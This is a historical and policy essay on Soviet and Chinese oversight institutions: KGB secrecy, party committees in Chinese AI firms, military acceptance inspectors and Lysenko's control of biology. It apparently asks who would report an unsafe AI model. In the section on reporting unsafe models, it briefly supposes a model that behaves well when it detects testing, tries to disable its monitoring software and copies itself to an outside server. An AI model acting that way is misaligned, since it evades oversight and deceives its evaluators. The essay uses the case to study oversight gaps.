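Ordinary KGB officers also had to investigate accidents, because nearly any unplanned event in a planned economy could be the work of an enemy. In Lithuania, they logged and investigated burnt haystacks, derailed trains and broken machines. Harrison and Zaksauskienė found that the cause was usually nature, carelessness or a private grudge.

This meant that an accident a ministry might have preferred to forget was recorded outside the ministry. But an investigator looking for a saboteur can close the case once he is satisfied that there was none, without finding out whether every pipe of that design will burst sooner or later. Finding that out would be much more useful for preventing the next accident.

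When officers did look into causes, they could be very candid. In its report on a February 1968 strike at a brickworks near Šiauliai, the KGB blamed, among other things, fuel shortages, frozen raw materials, poor organisation, a lack of showers and the managers' rudeness. The brickworks' ministry would probably not have described the causes that way. However, the KGB reported these problems only after the workers went on strike. The KGB's reports on construction faults at Chernobyl also show that its officers could pass on technical bad news when they thought it mattered.

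The secrecy they enforced made such news less likely to reach the people who could use it. Ministries' 1983 lists of secrets, which Lezina examined, included data on accidents, explosions and fires. As an invented example, suppose ten institutes use the same cooling pump, and each pump has a 10% chance a year of failing harmlessly. Engineers who hear only about their own pump have a 10% chance of getting a warning that year. If all ten institutes shared reports of their failures, the chance would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

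The KGB was one of the few organisations that could have made up for this, because it had officers at institutes belonging to many different ministries. Someone at headquarters would have had to compare the pump reports and then tell the engineers about each other's secret accidents. Harrison and Zaksauskienė say that the KGB did not analyse its data beyond a few sums. Probably nobody kept files on pumps as careful as those the KGB kept on people.

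In September 1957 a tank of nuclear waste exploded at the plutonium plant in the Urals, and the government did not admit it until 1989. In the meantime, Soviet ecologists studied the contaminated land and published papers that did not explain how the radioactivity had got there. In the 1970s the biologist Zhores Medvedev, living in exile in London, worked out from those papers that there had been a major accident. An engineer designing a waste tank in another Soviet ministry might never have heard of the accident.

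### The cost of secrecy

In *Accounting for Secrets*, Harrison (2013) compares the procedures to a turnover tax on government business, because somebody had to do extra work each time a secret paper changed hands. The records of secret papers were also secret, so they needed records of their own. If every ten secret papers required two more to track them, and those two required tracking at the same rate, the total would eventually reach 12.5 papers.

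Harrison used the files of the Lithuanian KGB to estimate that secrecy took up about a third of its staff's time, a burden he calls "surprisingly heavy". Most of the KGB's work was secret, so an institute that did a lot of open research would presumably have lost less. Nobody seems to have made the same estimate for a laboratory. Harrison and Zaksauskienė say that it would require the laboratories' own records.

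Siddiqi gives an example from 1969. Some engineers came back from a machine-tool exhibition in Paris and wrote a report of about 350 pages, which the ordinary typists typed. The engineers did not know that a recent order had made all reports on foreign trips secret. The first department told them to write the whole report out again by hand so that the typists who handled secret documents could retype it. The department gave way only after the head of the organisation intervened, and then stamped the back of every page to certify, falsely, that those typists had done the work.

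In January 1977 the KGB's chairman, Yuri Andropov, admitted in an order that unnecessary restrictions on the exchange of information were damaging scientific and technical progress. He called for a new list of state secrets, which appeared almost four years later and had 146 sections, compared with 12 in 1926. Harrison and Zaksauskienė found no evidence that the KGB ever studied the indirect costs of its own work.

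In *Secret Leviathan* (2023), Harrison describes secrecy as a trade-off. Up to a point, it helped the Bolsheviks both to control the state and to make it more capable, but beyond that point more secrecy made the regime safer and the state less capable. Even the highest officials could be denied information. Mikhail Gorbachev recalled that when he was already in the Politburo, he asked Andropov, by then the party leader, to let him see the state budget. Andropov laughed and told him it was off limits.

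A leader might still have thought the secrecy worthwhile, given how much the Soviet Union had to hide from its rivals. But to decide that, he would have needed some idea of how much it hindered research. The officers who could have told him had no reason to find out, because their superiors judged them on leaks and loyalty, not on how many useful conversations between engineers never took place.

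### The Novosibirsk Report

In April 1983 an economics institute of the Academy of Sciences in Novosibirsk held a closed conference on a paper by a team under the sociologist Tatyana Zaslavskaya. The paper only outlined a research project, took most of its examples from Siberian farming, and used ordinary Marxist language, but its argument was severe. Zaslavskaya argued that the system of central commands dated from the 1930s, when workers were poorly educated and did as they were told, and that it no longer suited the country. She expected officials whose jobs depended on the system to resist any change.

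The institute marked the paper "for internal use only" and numbered the copies. One got out, and in August the *Washington Post* published an account of the paper. According to Zaslavskaya, the KGB hunted for the missing copies and confiscated the rest, and the regional party committee reprimanded both her and the institute's director, Abel Aganbegyan. As with the rocket report of 1954, officials concentrated on finding the document. This time its contents mattered a great deal, but the KGB's search did not establish whether they were true.

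The restricted paper reached Gorbachev, who was then responsible for agriculture in the party leadership. He discussed it with other senior officials, and it probably influenced his attack on "administrative methods" at the party congress of 1986. Many scholars regard the paper as one of the first signs of perestroika, his programme of reform. Chinese internal reports succeeded in much the same way, with experts giving a leader arguments for something he was already inclined to do. But in 1983 Zaslavskaya could not have counted on Gorbachev taking over two years later.

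The restriction also kept the paper from people who could have tested its claims, such as farm managers and economists in other cities. The London journal *Survey* printed it in English in March 1984, when most Soviet economists still could not lawfully read it in Russian.

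## Party committees and state security inside Chinese firms and AI laboratories

Most Chinese AI companies work far more openly than Soviet rocket institutes did. They publish papers, compete for customers and often release their models for anyone to download. But the party and the security services have a presence in many of them through party branches, police offices, small state shareholdings and, more recently, controls on foreign travel.

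### State firms and institutes

Any Chinese workplace with at least three party members is supposed to have a party branch, and one with more than a hundred members normally has a party committee. Members attend study sessions and recruit colleagues. The committee's other powers depend mainly on who owns the workplace.

In a state firm, the party committee discusses major decisions, senior appointments, big projects and large payments before the board does. For example, if a state power company wants to spend 2 billion yuan on a data centre, the committee considers the plan before the board votes on it. The chairman of the board is usually also the party secretary, so the two bodies rarely disagree. Beck and Brødsgaard (2022), in *Corporate Governance with Chinese Characteristics*, conclude that the party dominates decisions and appointments in these firms. Zeng (2026), in *From Party Policy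 to Law*, adds that company law has formally recognised this authority since 2024.

Public research institutes and universities follow one of two patterns under the party's constitution. In some, the director is in charge, and the party committee supports and supervises the director. In others, including public universities, the director works under the committee, which decides the major questions.

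A committee with this much power knows a great deal about the organisation but is not well placed to report on it. If a data centre's cooling system turns out to be dangerous, the committee that approved the project would have to report its own mistake.

The Soviet factory party committee was a little more independent of management. From 1939 it had a "right of control", which let it inspect the director's work and demand explanations, although he still made the decisions. The party extended this right to committees in research institutes in 1971. In practice the committee often sided with the director. The secretary's superiors judged him, like the director, by whether the factory met its plan. He also needed the director's help to find flats for workers, and he was often an engineer who hoped to move into management.

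### How many private companies have a party branch

The usual figures for the share of private companies with a party organisation are hard to reconcile. An official count put it at 73% in 2017, but MacroPolo (2020) cites an official survey of 3,973 private firms that found only 48.3% in 2018, up from 35.6% in 2012. Among the 500 largest private companies, the share was 92% by 2020.

The party had 1.692 million organisations in enterprises of all kinds at the end of 2025, according to its latest statistics, which Xinhua published in June 2026 and which give no separate figure for private enterprises. China had more than 58 million private enterprises by May 2025, according to China Daily's *China sees increasing number of private sector entities* (2025). Even if every one of those party organisations were in a different private enterprise, only about 3% of private enterprises would have one.

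Part of the explanation is that one branch can cover several small firms. In Dezhou, in Shandong province, six party members from five internet companies share a branch. The 73% must also leave out many tiny businesses. Most large internet companies, though, appear to have a party organisation. Aifang Ma (2024), in *"Informal Regulation" of Private Internet Firms in China Through Party-Building*, checked an industry list of the top 100 internet firms of 2020 and found party organisations in 76 of the 89 private ones, including all those in the top 30. She relied on company websites and news reports, so some of the other 13 may have one but not advertise it.

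Ma also looked at which firms had no party branch. Size mattered, but the type of business seemed to matter more. Small companies near the bottom of the list usually had a branch if they published content or ran a platform for it, while those without one mostly sold services such as data storage or recruitment. This fits her view that the party worries chiefly about these companies' influence on public opinion.

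### What the branches do

The party's constitution asks branches in private firms to "guide and supervise" obedience to the law, protect workers' interests and promote the firm's healthy development. The branches have no power over management decisions. A 2012 party document suggested that firms invite the party secretary to important meetings but left decisions with management.

Some party branches do almost nothing but hold study sessions. The chief executive of Lion TCR, a small biotechnology company with a laboratory in Guangzhou, said in 2023 that its party committee had a mainly "symbolic function". At a family-owned resort company nearby, the party secretary was the director of arts and decorations. In *Navigating Unknown Waters*, Yan and Huang (2017) found that many branches set up during a campaign in Anhui province were inactive and that some owners used them for their own benefit.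 About half of the private companies listed on mainland exchanges had written the party into their charters by 2022, but roughly four in five of these only copied the standard wording from company law.

Larger firms take party work more seriously. CVTE, an electronics manufacturer in Guangzhou, had about 1,700 party members among its 6,000 employees in 2023. Its party committee consisted mostly of managers whose party roles matched their company jobs. The member for organisation ran human resources, the member for propaganda looked after the company's image, and the member for discipline inspection was the director of risk control.

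In that last pairing, the person who hears about the company's risks also has a line to the party, which should in principle suit a leader worried about hidden dangers. But he works for the company, and its party members, not a higher party body, elect the secretary he serves under. If he reported a serious fault to the city, he would be reporting his colleagues and probably himself.

In 76.7% of 722 important internet firms, the party secretary was also a senior manager, according to an official count quoted by Ma. Before Xi, firms could easily ignore a secretary who was not a senior manager, so this arrangement gives the party access to people who know what is going on. But it also gives the secretary the same reason his Soviet counterpart had to side with the director.

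Party branches in internet firms report to special party committees for the sector, led by local offices of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. According to Ma, the branches pass on staff opinions and grievances, along with the company's own complaints about hiring or unfair competition. The branches also recommend party members for important posts and help to police content. Weibo, the microblogging service, set up a party committee in 2015 under pressure from the authorities in Beijing and assigned party members as moderators. At NetEase, a games and internet company, a team guided by the party committee reviewed news and advertising during two party congresses and made more than 200 suggestions.

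When the leadership wants to change what a company does, it tends to use regulators rather than the party organization inside the company. Alibaba set up a party branch in 2000 and had 3,300 party members by 2018. In November 2020 regulators halted the share sale of its financial affiliate, Ant, and in 2021 they fined Alibaba a record 18.228 billion yuan for abusing its market position.

### Shares, police and secrets

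The state can also gain a seat on a company's board by buying a "special management share", a stake of typically 1% that carries rights a stake that small would not normally bring. In April 2021 a company owned by state bodies, including a fund set up by the internet regulator, bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. Weibo had sold a similar stake the year before, and one of Alibaba's media subsidiaries followed in 2023.

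A director can ask questions and read the board's papers without depending on the party secretary. But he will learn that a product failed a safety test only if somebody includes it in those papers or he thinks to ask. The investors have concentrated on media companies, and the first director at ByteDance was an official of the internet regulator, so his questions were probably about content.

The police have their own offices in some companies. In 2015 the Ministry of Public Security announced that it would place network security officers inside major websites and internet firms to learn of illegal activity early. The officers look for forbidden posts and crimes such as fraud.

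China's nearest equivalent to the Soviet first department is the secrecy office. Under the state secrets law, revised in 2024, organisations that handle classified material must have such an office or appoint staff to do its work. An AI company with a military contract would need one, at least for that contract, but a company that only runs a public chatbot might not.

State security can demand help from any organisation or citizen, because the National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges them all to assist intelligence work. Rules issued in 2021 also let the Ministry of State Security list organisations at particular risk of espionage, which must then train their staff, brief them before trips abroad and interview them afterwards. A company therefore has to answer when an officer asks about a foreign visitor, but the intelligence law does not oblige it to report, unasked, that its own product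 is dangerous.

### What is known about the AI developers

Travel controls are the best-reported sign of state interest in AI researchers, though most of the details come from unnamed sources. In early 2025, officials advised leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, according to the *Wall Street Journal*. By May 2026, some people at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval before going abroad, according to *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. Officials chose them for their importance to the country as well as their rank or employer. The number of people affected does not seem to be publicly known.

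The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* also reports that companies were asking top researchers to hand in their passports. The Bloomberg text mentions this practice only for state firms and party officials, so this claim is less well supported than the one about permits.

In late September 2026 Bloomberg reported that the travel controls had been extended to some executives' families. The Ukrainian site InternetUA, relaying the story, said the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives needed permission even for short trips.

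The evidence is firmer for the rules that took effect on 15 September 2026. The National Law Review's *China Links Export Controls to Exit Bans* explains that breaking the rules on technology exports can now lead to an exit ban if it may endanger national, industrial or technological security. The regulation sets no time limit for these bans. ETV Bharat's *China Can Block Citizens From Leaving The Country Over National Security* (2026) adds that the authorities need not tell the person concerned if doing so could harm national security or a criminal investigation. The internet regulator said that ordinary travellers had nothing to fear. The political scientist Chong Ja Ian, quoted in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), thinks only actual cases will show outsiders how widely the rules apply.

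After Meta agreed to buy Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore, Chinese authorities reportedly barred two of its founders from leaving China during an investigation. Beijing then ordered Meta to undo the purchase. In September 2026, InternetUA, citing Gizmodo, reported that the internet regulator was also looking into whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed their users' queries to Claude, an American model. This account is secondhand and may be missing details. In both cases, officials were concerned about technology or data leaving the country.

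Much less is public about party branches in the newer laboratories. The table separates what is on record or in the press from reasonable inferences.

| Developer | Recorded or reported | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Party branch since 2000; travel permits for some AI staff | Party members work on its models |
| ByteDance | Party committee; state-appointed director at its main Chinese subsidiary | The director could ask about AI products |
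| DeepSeek | Travel permits for some staff; inquiry into user data | It has a party branch or shares one |
| Moonshot | Inquiry into user data | The same |
| Zhipu | Investment from city governments | The same, and officials who want it to succeed |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Government-backed research institute | A party committee with more say than in a private firm |

The inference about party branches is fairly safe. China has 101 million party members, about one person in fourteen, and a laboratory with 150 employees would have the three members a branch requires if one in fifty had joined. DeepSeek and Moonshot also run chatbots for the public, which puts them in the group that local officials press hardest. But Ma notes that firms with enough members do not always form a branch and seldom get into trouble for it. A branch at DeepSeek might also be busy, like CVTE's, or idle, like Lion's.

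### Who would report an unsafe model

Suppose an engineer at a private developer finds that a new model behaves well whenever it detects that it is being tested, but at other times tries to switch off the software that monitors it. The company plans to release the model in three weeks, and her manager says the problem can wait.

An employee who finds a fault before a release could go to the party secretary, but he is probably a vice-president who wants the release to go ahead. The police officer stationed at the firm would ask whether anyone had committed a crime. The state's director on the board may not hear about the fault until the next meeting. Central inspection teams visit state firms and universities, not private companies. State security would be concerned mainly with whether she had discussed the fault with someone abroad.

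As far as their published duties show, none of these people is responsible for checking whether a model is safe, and little in their work would train them to do so. Unpublished instructions may exist, and officials could add the task quickly if the leadership asked for it. The internet regulator would be the natural place to send reports on model safety, because it already leads the party committees for internet firms and registers public AI services. But its experience is mostly in judging models' answers to users, which is of limited help in identifying an unsafe model that gives acceptable answers.

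Security officers guarding a model against theft might happen to detect it copying itself to an outside server, because they would be watching for large transfers of data out of the building. The alarm would be the same in both cases, and the Lithuanian KGB's habit of looking for saboteurs behind every accident suggests that officers could be slow to consider that no thief was involved.

Some of the engineers are party members, which gives the party better technical knowledge inside these companies than most inspectors have. An engineer who found a fault could raise it at a branch meeting, or write to a higher party body without going through her company. She would have to weigh this against the risk to her freedom to travel. If officials treated her test results as sensitive technology and she sent them to a foreign expert for a second opinion, she could lose the right to leave the country.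 Even sending them to a Chinese ministry would draw attention to how much she knows, and people whom officials consider important now need permission to travel.

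## Military representatives as quality inspectors in defence factories

From 1930 the Soviet defence ministry kept its own officers, called military representatives, in the factories that supplied it, and they could refuse weapons that fell short of the agreed standard. The ministry paid them, they were in the plant all year, and many were engineers. Unlike the officials stationed in Chinese technology companies, they worked for people who had to go to war with what the factories made. Soldiers could die if a gun misfired, so no other Soviet inspector had better reasons to look for faults.

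Factories already had quality-control departments, but the director controlled them, and he needed to meet his plan. Markevich and Harrison (2006), in *Quality, Experience, and Monopoly*, describe a department head at an armament factory who would not pass defective goods without a written order. The director gave way, but sacked him two months later. Another director stopped a cable of complaint from his quality chief to the ministry.

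The army had also wanted powers over appointments, plans and investment in the defence industry. Two of its leaders, Mikhail Tukhachevsky and Iosif Unshlikht, proposed this in 1927, but the political leadership refused. Markevich and Harrison think Stalin preferred to keep soldiers and industrialists in conflict. The conflict probably also helped keep him informed, because the two sides had opposite reasons for slanting what they told him.

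### From specification to payment

For an order of artillery shell cases, the defence ministry and the industrial ministry first agreed on a specification, which neither could change alone. While the factory worked on the order, the military representative could enter any part of the site, day or night, and read the technical papers. The factory's inspectors checked the finished cases, and the representative then tested them again. In the first nine months of 1940, one munitions factory made 6.6 million shell cases. Its inspectors scrapped 2.74% of them, and the military representative scrapped another 10.5%.

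The factory could repair rejected goods and present them again. If the representative still refused them, the factory lost revenue, and its managers and workers could lose their bonuses.

The power to refuse goods made a military representative much stronger than an inspector who could only report. As *Guns and Rubles* points out, a buyer may know about a defect without being able to prove it to a third party. A representative who distrusted a weld could withhold acceptance at once, and the factory then had to persuade somebody that he was wrong. Under the model contract of 1940, the factory had five days to object, after which the two sides held a joint meeting. Going to court was much less useful. Markevich and Harrison found only one representative who tried to have managers prosecuted for bad goods, and the court doubted his case.

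However, repeated testing gave faulty weapons more chances to pass. In January and February 1934 the Tula gun factory presented 3,000 carbines for acceptance a total of 23,000 times, or nearly eight times each on average. If a faulty carbine has a 20% chance of passing each test and the factory keeps presenting it without repairing it, it has an 83% chance of passing within eight attempts.

The representative also judged a weapon mainly against its specification. If the specification was bad, a weapon that met it could pass every test.

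### Bargaining over price and quality

Soviet defence factories could refuse the army's orders, and some orders went unplaced as a result, according to *Voenpriemka* ("military acceptance") by Harrison and Simonov (2000). Officials called the yearly negotiations the "contracts campaign", which dragged on through January and February.

Representatives were also supposed to check costs, but factories kept them away from the accounts, sometimes by claiming that the figures were secret under rules meant to guard against foreign spies. In 1935 the army was paying 123,900 roubles a tonne for a chemical product that cost at most 70,000 to make, although the permitted markup was 3%. The army often agreed only a provisional price at first and a final one after the factory had run up its costs, so it also paid for spoiled goods.

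Factories could not keep the representatives away from the goods themselves, so the two sides had to come to terms over quality. Markevich and Harrison describe this with a small model. The army expects each batch to be better than the last by an amount *γ*, and rejects a share *β* of output for each unit by which quality falls short of that expectation. The factory raises quality above its bare minimum by *α* times the share the army rejected last time. If the two sides settle down, the army rejects

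*r* = *βγ*

and quality ends up *αβγ* above the minimum.

Suppose the factory's minimum is 60 points out of 100 and the army always wants ten points more than it last got. The army rejects 2% of output for each missing point, and the factory adds one point for every 5% rejected. The army will then keep rejecting 20% of output and get a quality of 64. If it wanted twenty points more each time, it would get 68 but have to reject 40%. The army can't push much further, because if either side reacts too strongly to the other (*αβ* above one half), quality keeps swinging.

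A high rejection rate could therefore continue for years even when both sides were acting rationally. The army rejected goods to show that it was serious about quality, and the factory accepted the rejections partly to show that the standard was hard to meet. But the threat of rejection works only when the factory delivers regular batches. An inspector has less leverage over a single reactor or missile silo that the army badly needs.

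### Why officers accepted bad weapons

The obvious way for a factory to avoid strict inspection was to buy off the military representative. In August 1933 the secret police reported that many defence factories had bonus funds for military inspectors, whose bonuses usually rose with the amount of goods they passed. The government banned these payments in 1934. In April 1938 the defence minister, Kliment Voroshilov, also had to forbid his officers to accept flats, furniture or cars from the factories. A new statute in 1939 repeated the ban on payments and favours, which suggests that the earlier orders had not worked well.

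Markevich and Harrison found only one documented case of attempted bribery. In 1936 the director of a munitions factory with an urgent order for Spain offered a representative money to accept substandard goods, and the representative reported him. Other cases may be in files that are still closed, or bribery may have been rare because the army paid well. In 1947 a quality inspector on one factory's own staff earned about 400 roubles a month, while the officers there earned up to 2,000. Housing was harder to deal with because the factory usually controlled the flats that officers needed.

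The army's need for weapons was probably a bigger problem. A representative could reject a few bad batches, but he could not leave his superiors without deliveries for long, and if the factory was a monopoly supplier, the army could not buy elsewhere. His superiors in the purchasing departments had their own delivery plans to meet, so they tended to accept defects that combat officers would not have accepted.

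This made representatives rather poor at reporting late deliveries. At the end of a month they often went along with *pripiski* (invented output). In 1944 a representative and a director signed a joint cable to report that an armament factory had completed 101.5% of its April programme, though they knew the figure included part of May's output. Representatives had reported only two of the defence cases of *pripiski* that Markevich and Harrison found in the party inspectors' files.

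During the war the need for weapons became desperate. At one large tank factory, only 7% of the tanks the army accepted in 1942 were free of recorded defects, although this rose to 49% by 1945. In July 1943, military representatives across the industry eventually accepted 99% of the tanks they were offered. An army in retreat may well have been right to take a flawed tank over none, but a senior officer recalled an engagement on the Stalingrad front in which only about a quarter of the Soviet tanks took part.

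The penalties for mistakes also pushed representatives towards leniency. They were almost never punished for accepting shoddy goods, even after fatal air accidents, though émigrés later described a few who went to prison for hiding defects in tank turrets and submarines. Rejecting too much could be dangerous. In April 1938, during the Terror, a workshop chief at an aircraft factory wrote to Nikolai Yezhov, head of the secret police, and accused a representative called Mikhailov of sabotage for scrapping good parts. The industrial ministry investigated, upheld the charge and added that he had links to arrested "enemies of the people". The archives contain no record of what happened to him.

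Senior officers sometimes suppressed complaints too. In 1939 party inspectors found that representatives at an aircraft factory had accepted planes with machine guns that did not work and with iron rivets in place of a stronger alloy. The head of the air force's purchasing department had called communists who complained "cry-babies" and threatened to dismiss them.

These examples make the system look worse than it was, because Markevich and Harrison were looking for disputes over quality. They say that Soviet weapons had earned a good reputation by the end of the war. Representatives rejected much more than the factories' own inspectors did, and complaints from the troops helped the army find defects that the representatives had missed.

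### Gospriemka

In January 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev's government tried to copy military acceptance in civilian industry. A former leader of the aircraft industry ran the new system, *gospriemka* ("state acceptance"), which put outside inspectors into some 1,500 factories. These factories were 3% of Soviet industrial enterprises but made about a fifth of industrial output and 60% of civilian machinery.

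The inspectors were strict at first. According to the CIA's *The Soviet Quality Control Campaign* (1987), the backlog of rejected goods in January and February averaged 10 to 20% of total production. Industrial output growth fell to 0.6% in the first quarter, though bad weather and transport problems also contributed. One brigade leader wrote that his workers' pay had dropped by 30%. Workers at an instrument plant in Kazakhstan stopped work after none of their truck scales passed inspection.

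Rejections were 20% lower in the second quarter than in the first. Some factories had improved, with better measuring instruments or new machines, but many had found ways round the inspectors. One plant put off inspections until dark, when defects were harder to see. Latvian factories sent rejected bicycles back to the workshop, supposedly for repair, and then shipped them straight to the shops. At least four factories called workers back after the inspectors had gone home and delivered what they made that evening. Another presented the same faulty scales four times in one day until the inspector gave in. Managers also obtained exemptions. An instrument plant near Moscow got more than 40 "temporary" changes to its technical documents in about five months, so that it could lawfully keep making substandard goods.

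*Pravda* printed a complaint from a Moscow woman who had saved for three years to buy a television. The set carried the new inspection stamp, but it wobbled on legs of different lengths and stopped working after an hour and a half. The CIA relied mostly on the Soviet press, which had its own reasons for choosing vivid failures, but the agency also concluded that a good part of the recovery came from relaxed standards.

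The government planned to add another 727 enterprises to the system in January 1988, but by the end of the decade it had let the system lapse. By then its leaders were moving towards market reforms, and many reformers saw the inspectors as another bureaucratic obstacle. Workers who had lost pay under the system were unlikely to defend it.

Harrison and Simonov give a more basic reason for its failure. Military acceptance worked, as far as it did, because defence factories had first claim on good materials and skilled workers. If an inspector at a tank factory refused bad steel, the ministry could find better steel elsewhere, perhaps by taking it from a tractor factory. Once the tractor factory had an inspector too, he could refuse the bad steel that remained, but the factory had nowhere to get better steel.

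Gospriemka's inspectors also had less reason than military representatives to care about the product. They worked for the state committee for standards, which would not use the televisions or bicycles they inspected. Military representatives worked for the army that would use the tanks, so they had reason to make sure the tanks worked, even though they might tolerate defects because the army needed the tanks.

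### Chinese military representatives

China adopted the Soviet system in the 1950s. Susan Puska, Debra Geary and Joe McReynolds describe its later form in *Commissars of Weapons Production* (2014). The People's Liberation Army stations officers in the factories and research institutes that supply it, where they supervise contracts, check quality and accept finished equipment. They answer to the armed forces' equipment departments, not to the companies.

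In January 2016 Xi Jinping reorganised the top of this structure, replacing the General Armament Department with the Equipment Development Department under the Central Military Commission. New regulations in 2021 and 2022 covered procurement and the supervision of contracts. Historians cannot yet say how well the representatives do their work, because the Chinese files that would show how much they reject are closed.

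### The Rocket Force and equipment purges

Since 2023 China has removed many of the people who ran its weapons procurement. Several had commanded the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based nuclear missiles, or had bought equipment for it. Chinese authorities have announced the removals but have not confirmed claims that missiles were defective.

| Date | Event or claim | Basis |
|---|---|---|
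| July 2023 | The Rocket Force gets a new commander and political commissar, both from other services | Official |
| July 2023 | The Equipment Development Department asks for tips about procurement abuses since October 2017 | Official notice |
| December 2023 | Nine generals lose their seats in the legislature, many of them from the Rocket Force or equipment posts | Official, no detailed reasons |
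| January 2024 | Some missiles contained water instead of fuel, and some silo lids did not work properly | Bloomberg, citing unnamed people on US intelligence assessments |
| June 2024 | The party expels two former defence ministers, Li Shangfu and Wei Fenghe, for bribery and other offences | Official |
| December 2024 | Fraud in silo construction may have been behind some removals | US Defense Department report, without published evidence |
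| October 2025 | The party expels nine senior officers, including the Rocket Force commander appointed in 2023 | Official |

Li ran the Equipment Development Department from 2017 to 2022, and the party accused him of corrupting the whole field of military equipment. Wei was the first commander of the Rocket Force. Zhang Youxia, the purged vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, ran the department before Li, but he was accused of disloyalty, which is weaker evidence of a procurement scandal.

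There is particular reason to doubt the story about water. Many of China's missiles burn solid fuel, which nobody could replace with water. Crews normally fill the liquid-fuelled ones shortly before launch, so any missing fuel would more likely be the fault of a unit or depot than of a factory. In Chinese, "injecting water" also means padding something, such as figures, and that meaning may have been lost in translation. The claim about silo lids is more plausible as a construction fault, but nobody outside government has been able to check it.

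### Why the resident inspectors did not stop it

Some of the abuses probably happened where the military representatives could not see them. If a company bribed an official in Beijing for a contract and then delivered missiles that met the specification, the officer at the factory would test and properly accept them without learning about the bribe. He might notice that the price was absurd, but Soviet representatives who noticed such prices could seldom do much about them.

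If the products themselves were bad, an honest representative faced a different problem. He reported up through the equipment departments, and the man at the top for five of those years was taking bribes himself. The Soviet air force had the same problem on a smaller scale in 1939. The representative's great advantage is that he works for the customer, but he loses much of it if the customer's purchasing officials are corrupt.

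The Chinese military also had fewer chances than the Soviet army to discover defects through use. Soviet combat units made 77 complaints about cracked tank hulls in April and May 1943 alone. China has not fought a major war since 1979, and its leaders hope never to fire their nuclear missiles. A test launch uses up the missile, so the Rocket Force can test only a few. It can test silo lids more easily, but its own officers run those tests, and their commanders may not have wanted to hear the results.

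The request for tips in July 2023 suggests that the leadership did not think its resident inspectors had told it enough. The department that made the request was near the top of the system those inspectors reported to. Beijing has not said whether any representatives had reported the abuses earlier, or what happened to any who did.

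## Scientific review under political authority: Lysenko and the Siberian rivers

Soviet leaders needed scientists to tell them whether a new theory of heredity would feed the country, and what would happen if engineers sent part of a Siberian river south. No one could answer these questions by testing against a written specification, as a military representative could test a shell case. In both cases, many scientists warned that the programme was unsound. The agronomist Trofim Lysenko still kept his power over biology for most of three decades, whereas the Politburo stopped the river project in 1986, before anyone had built the main canal.

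### Lysenko's promises

Lysenko came from a Ukrainian peasant family and made his name in the late 1920s with vernalization, which means chilling damp winter wheat seed so that it can be sown in spring. Winter wheat needs a cold spell before it will flower, so farmers normally sow it in autumn. The effect is real, but *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019) points out that earlier researchers in three countries had not found that it raised yields. Lysenko said it would raise them greatly, and that treated plants would pass the change on to their descendants.

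By the 1940s Lysenko's doctrine denied that genes existed and held that growers could "retrain" plants through their surroundings and that one species could suddenly arise inside another. The cytologist Vladimir Aleksandrov's memoir *Difficult Years of Soviet Biology* (1993) lists the farming methods that went with it, including planting potatoes in summer, sowing winter wheat on Siberian stubble and breeding cows for richer milk. Farms had to adopt each method over huge areas without proper trials, and when it failed, Lysenko covered up the failure with false data and a new proposal.

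Soviet leaders wanted quick results because collectivisation had ruined farming. In 1931 they ordered scientists to produce outstanding new crop varieties within four or five years, over the protests of leading breeders, according to Soyfer (2001). Lysenko said he could do it in two or three years. A leader who chooses between experts by their promises will tend to pick the least careful one, and will need several harvests to discover the mistake.

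The historian David Joravsky argued in *The Lysenko Affair* (1970) that officials backed Lysenko mainly because they believed his methods worked on farms, not because Marxism required them to reject genes. The timing supports this view, since the government ordered mass vernalization in 1931, a year before Isai Prezent, who supplied most of Lysenko's Marxist arguments, joined him. But theory probably mattered more later, since Stalin believed that organisms could inherit acquired traits.

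Checking Lysenko's claims required statistics, which he rejected. Suppose yields on similar fields vary by about 20% (one standard deviation) because of soil and weather. If researchers treat *n* fields and leave *n* untreated, the standard error of the difference is

20% × √(2/*n*)

With eight fields in each group, the error is 10%, so an ineffective treatment will appear to add at least 10% to the harvest about one time in six. Detecting a real gain of 5% with reasonable confidence would require about 128 fields in each group.

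Lysenko collected much of his evidence for vernalization, a treatment of seeds before sowing, through questionnaires to collective farms, whose chairmen knew what the government hoped to hear. The breeder Petr Konstantinov compared treated and untreated seeds at dozens of stations over several years and found almost no average gain in yield. He and two colleagues published their criticism in 1936. By then farms had also found that the treatment took too much labour and could stop seeds from germinating. Lysenko blamed enemies, an explanation that appealed to Stalin.

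Historians still disagree about whether Lysenko believed his own results. *A Brief History of Soviet Biology Under Lysenkoism* (2025) finds enough inconsistencies in his papers to suggest deliberate deceit. Aleksandrov recalls that Lysenko told his followers they had to believe in a result to obtain it, which would have made fraud and self-deception hard to tell apart.

### Control of posts and journals

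Lysenko became president of the Lenin Academy of Agricultural Sciences in 1938 and took over the Institute of Genetics in 1940. He was also deputy chairman of the committee that awarded Stalin Prizes and, later, of the commission that confirmed higher degrees. A young biologist whose experiments contradicted him could therefore depend on him for her job, her doctorate and her chance of a prize. Nikolai Krementsov's *Stalinist Science* (1997) showed that party offices controlled appointments to institutes and journals through the same *nomenklatura* lists they used for factories. A scientist with the party's support could fill the posts from which others might have criticised him.

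The police removed many of Lysenko's opponents. They shot 12 of the agricultural academy's 52 full members on false charges between 1936 and 1938. The best-known victim was Nikolai Vavilov, who had collected seeds in some fifty countries and had helped Lysenko early in his career. In June 1939 Lysenko and Prezent complained to the prime minister, Molotov, that Vavilov's public remarks were anti-Soviet. The police arrested Vavilov in 1940, and he starved to death in prison in 1943. He had also organised the state's system for testing crop varieties, so his arrest weakened one of the few bodies that could have checked Lysenko's claims.

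After the war, biologists and plant breeders sent the Central Committee many letters about Lysenko. In December 1945 leaders of the Academy of Sciences, the country's senior scientific body, objected to Lysenko's election to its presidium. Geneticists also looked for help abroad. In *A "Second Front" in Soviet Genetics*, Krementsov (1996) complained that historians had neglected this part of the story. Western colleagues supported the Soviet geneticists while the Soviet Union and the West were allies, but once the Cold War began, this support made the geneticists look disloyal. In 1947 the authorities put the geneticist Anton Zhebrak before an "honour court" over an article he had published in the American journal *Science*.

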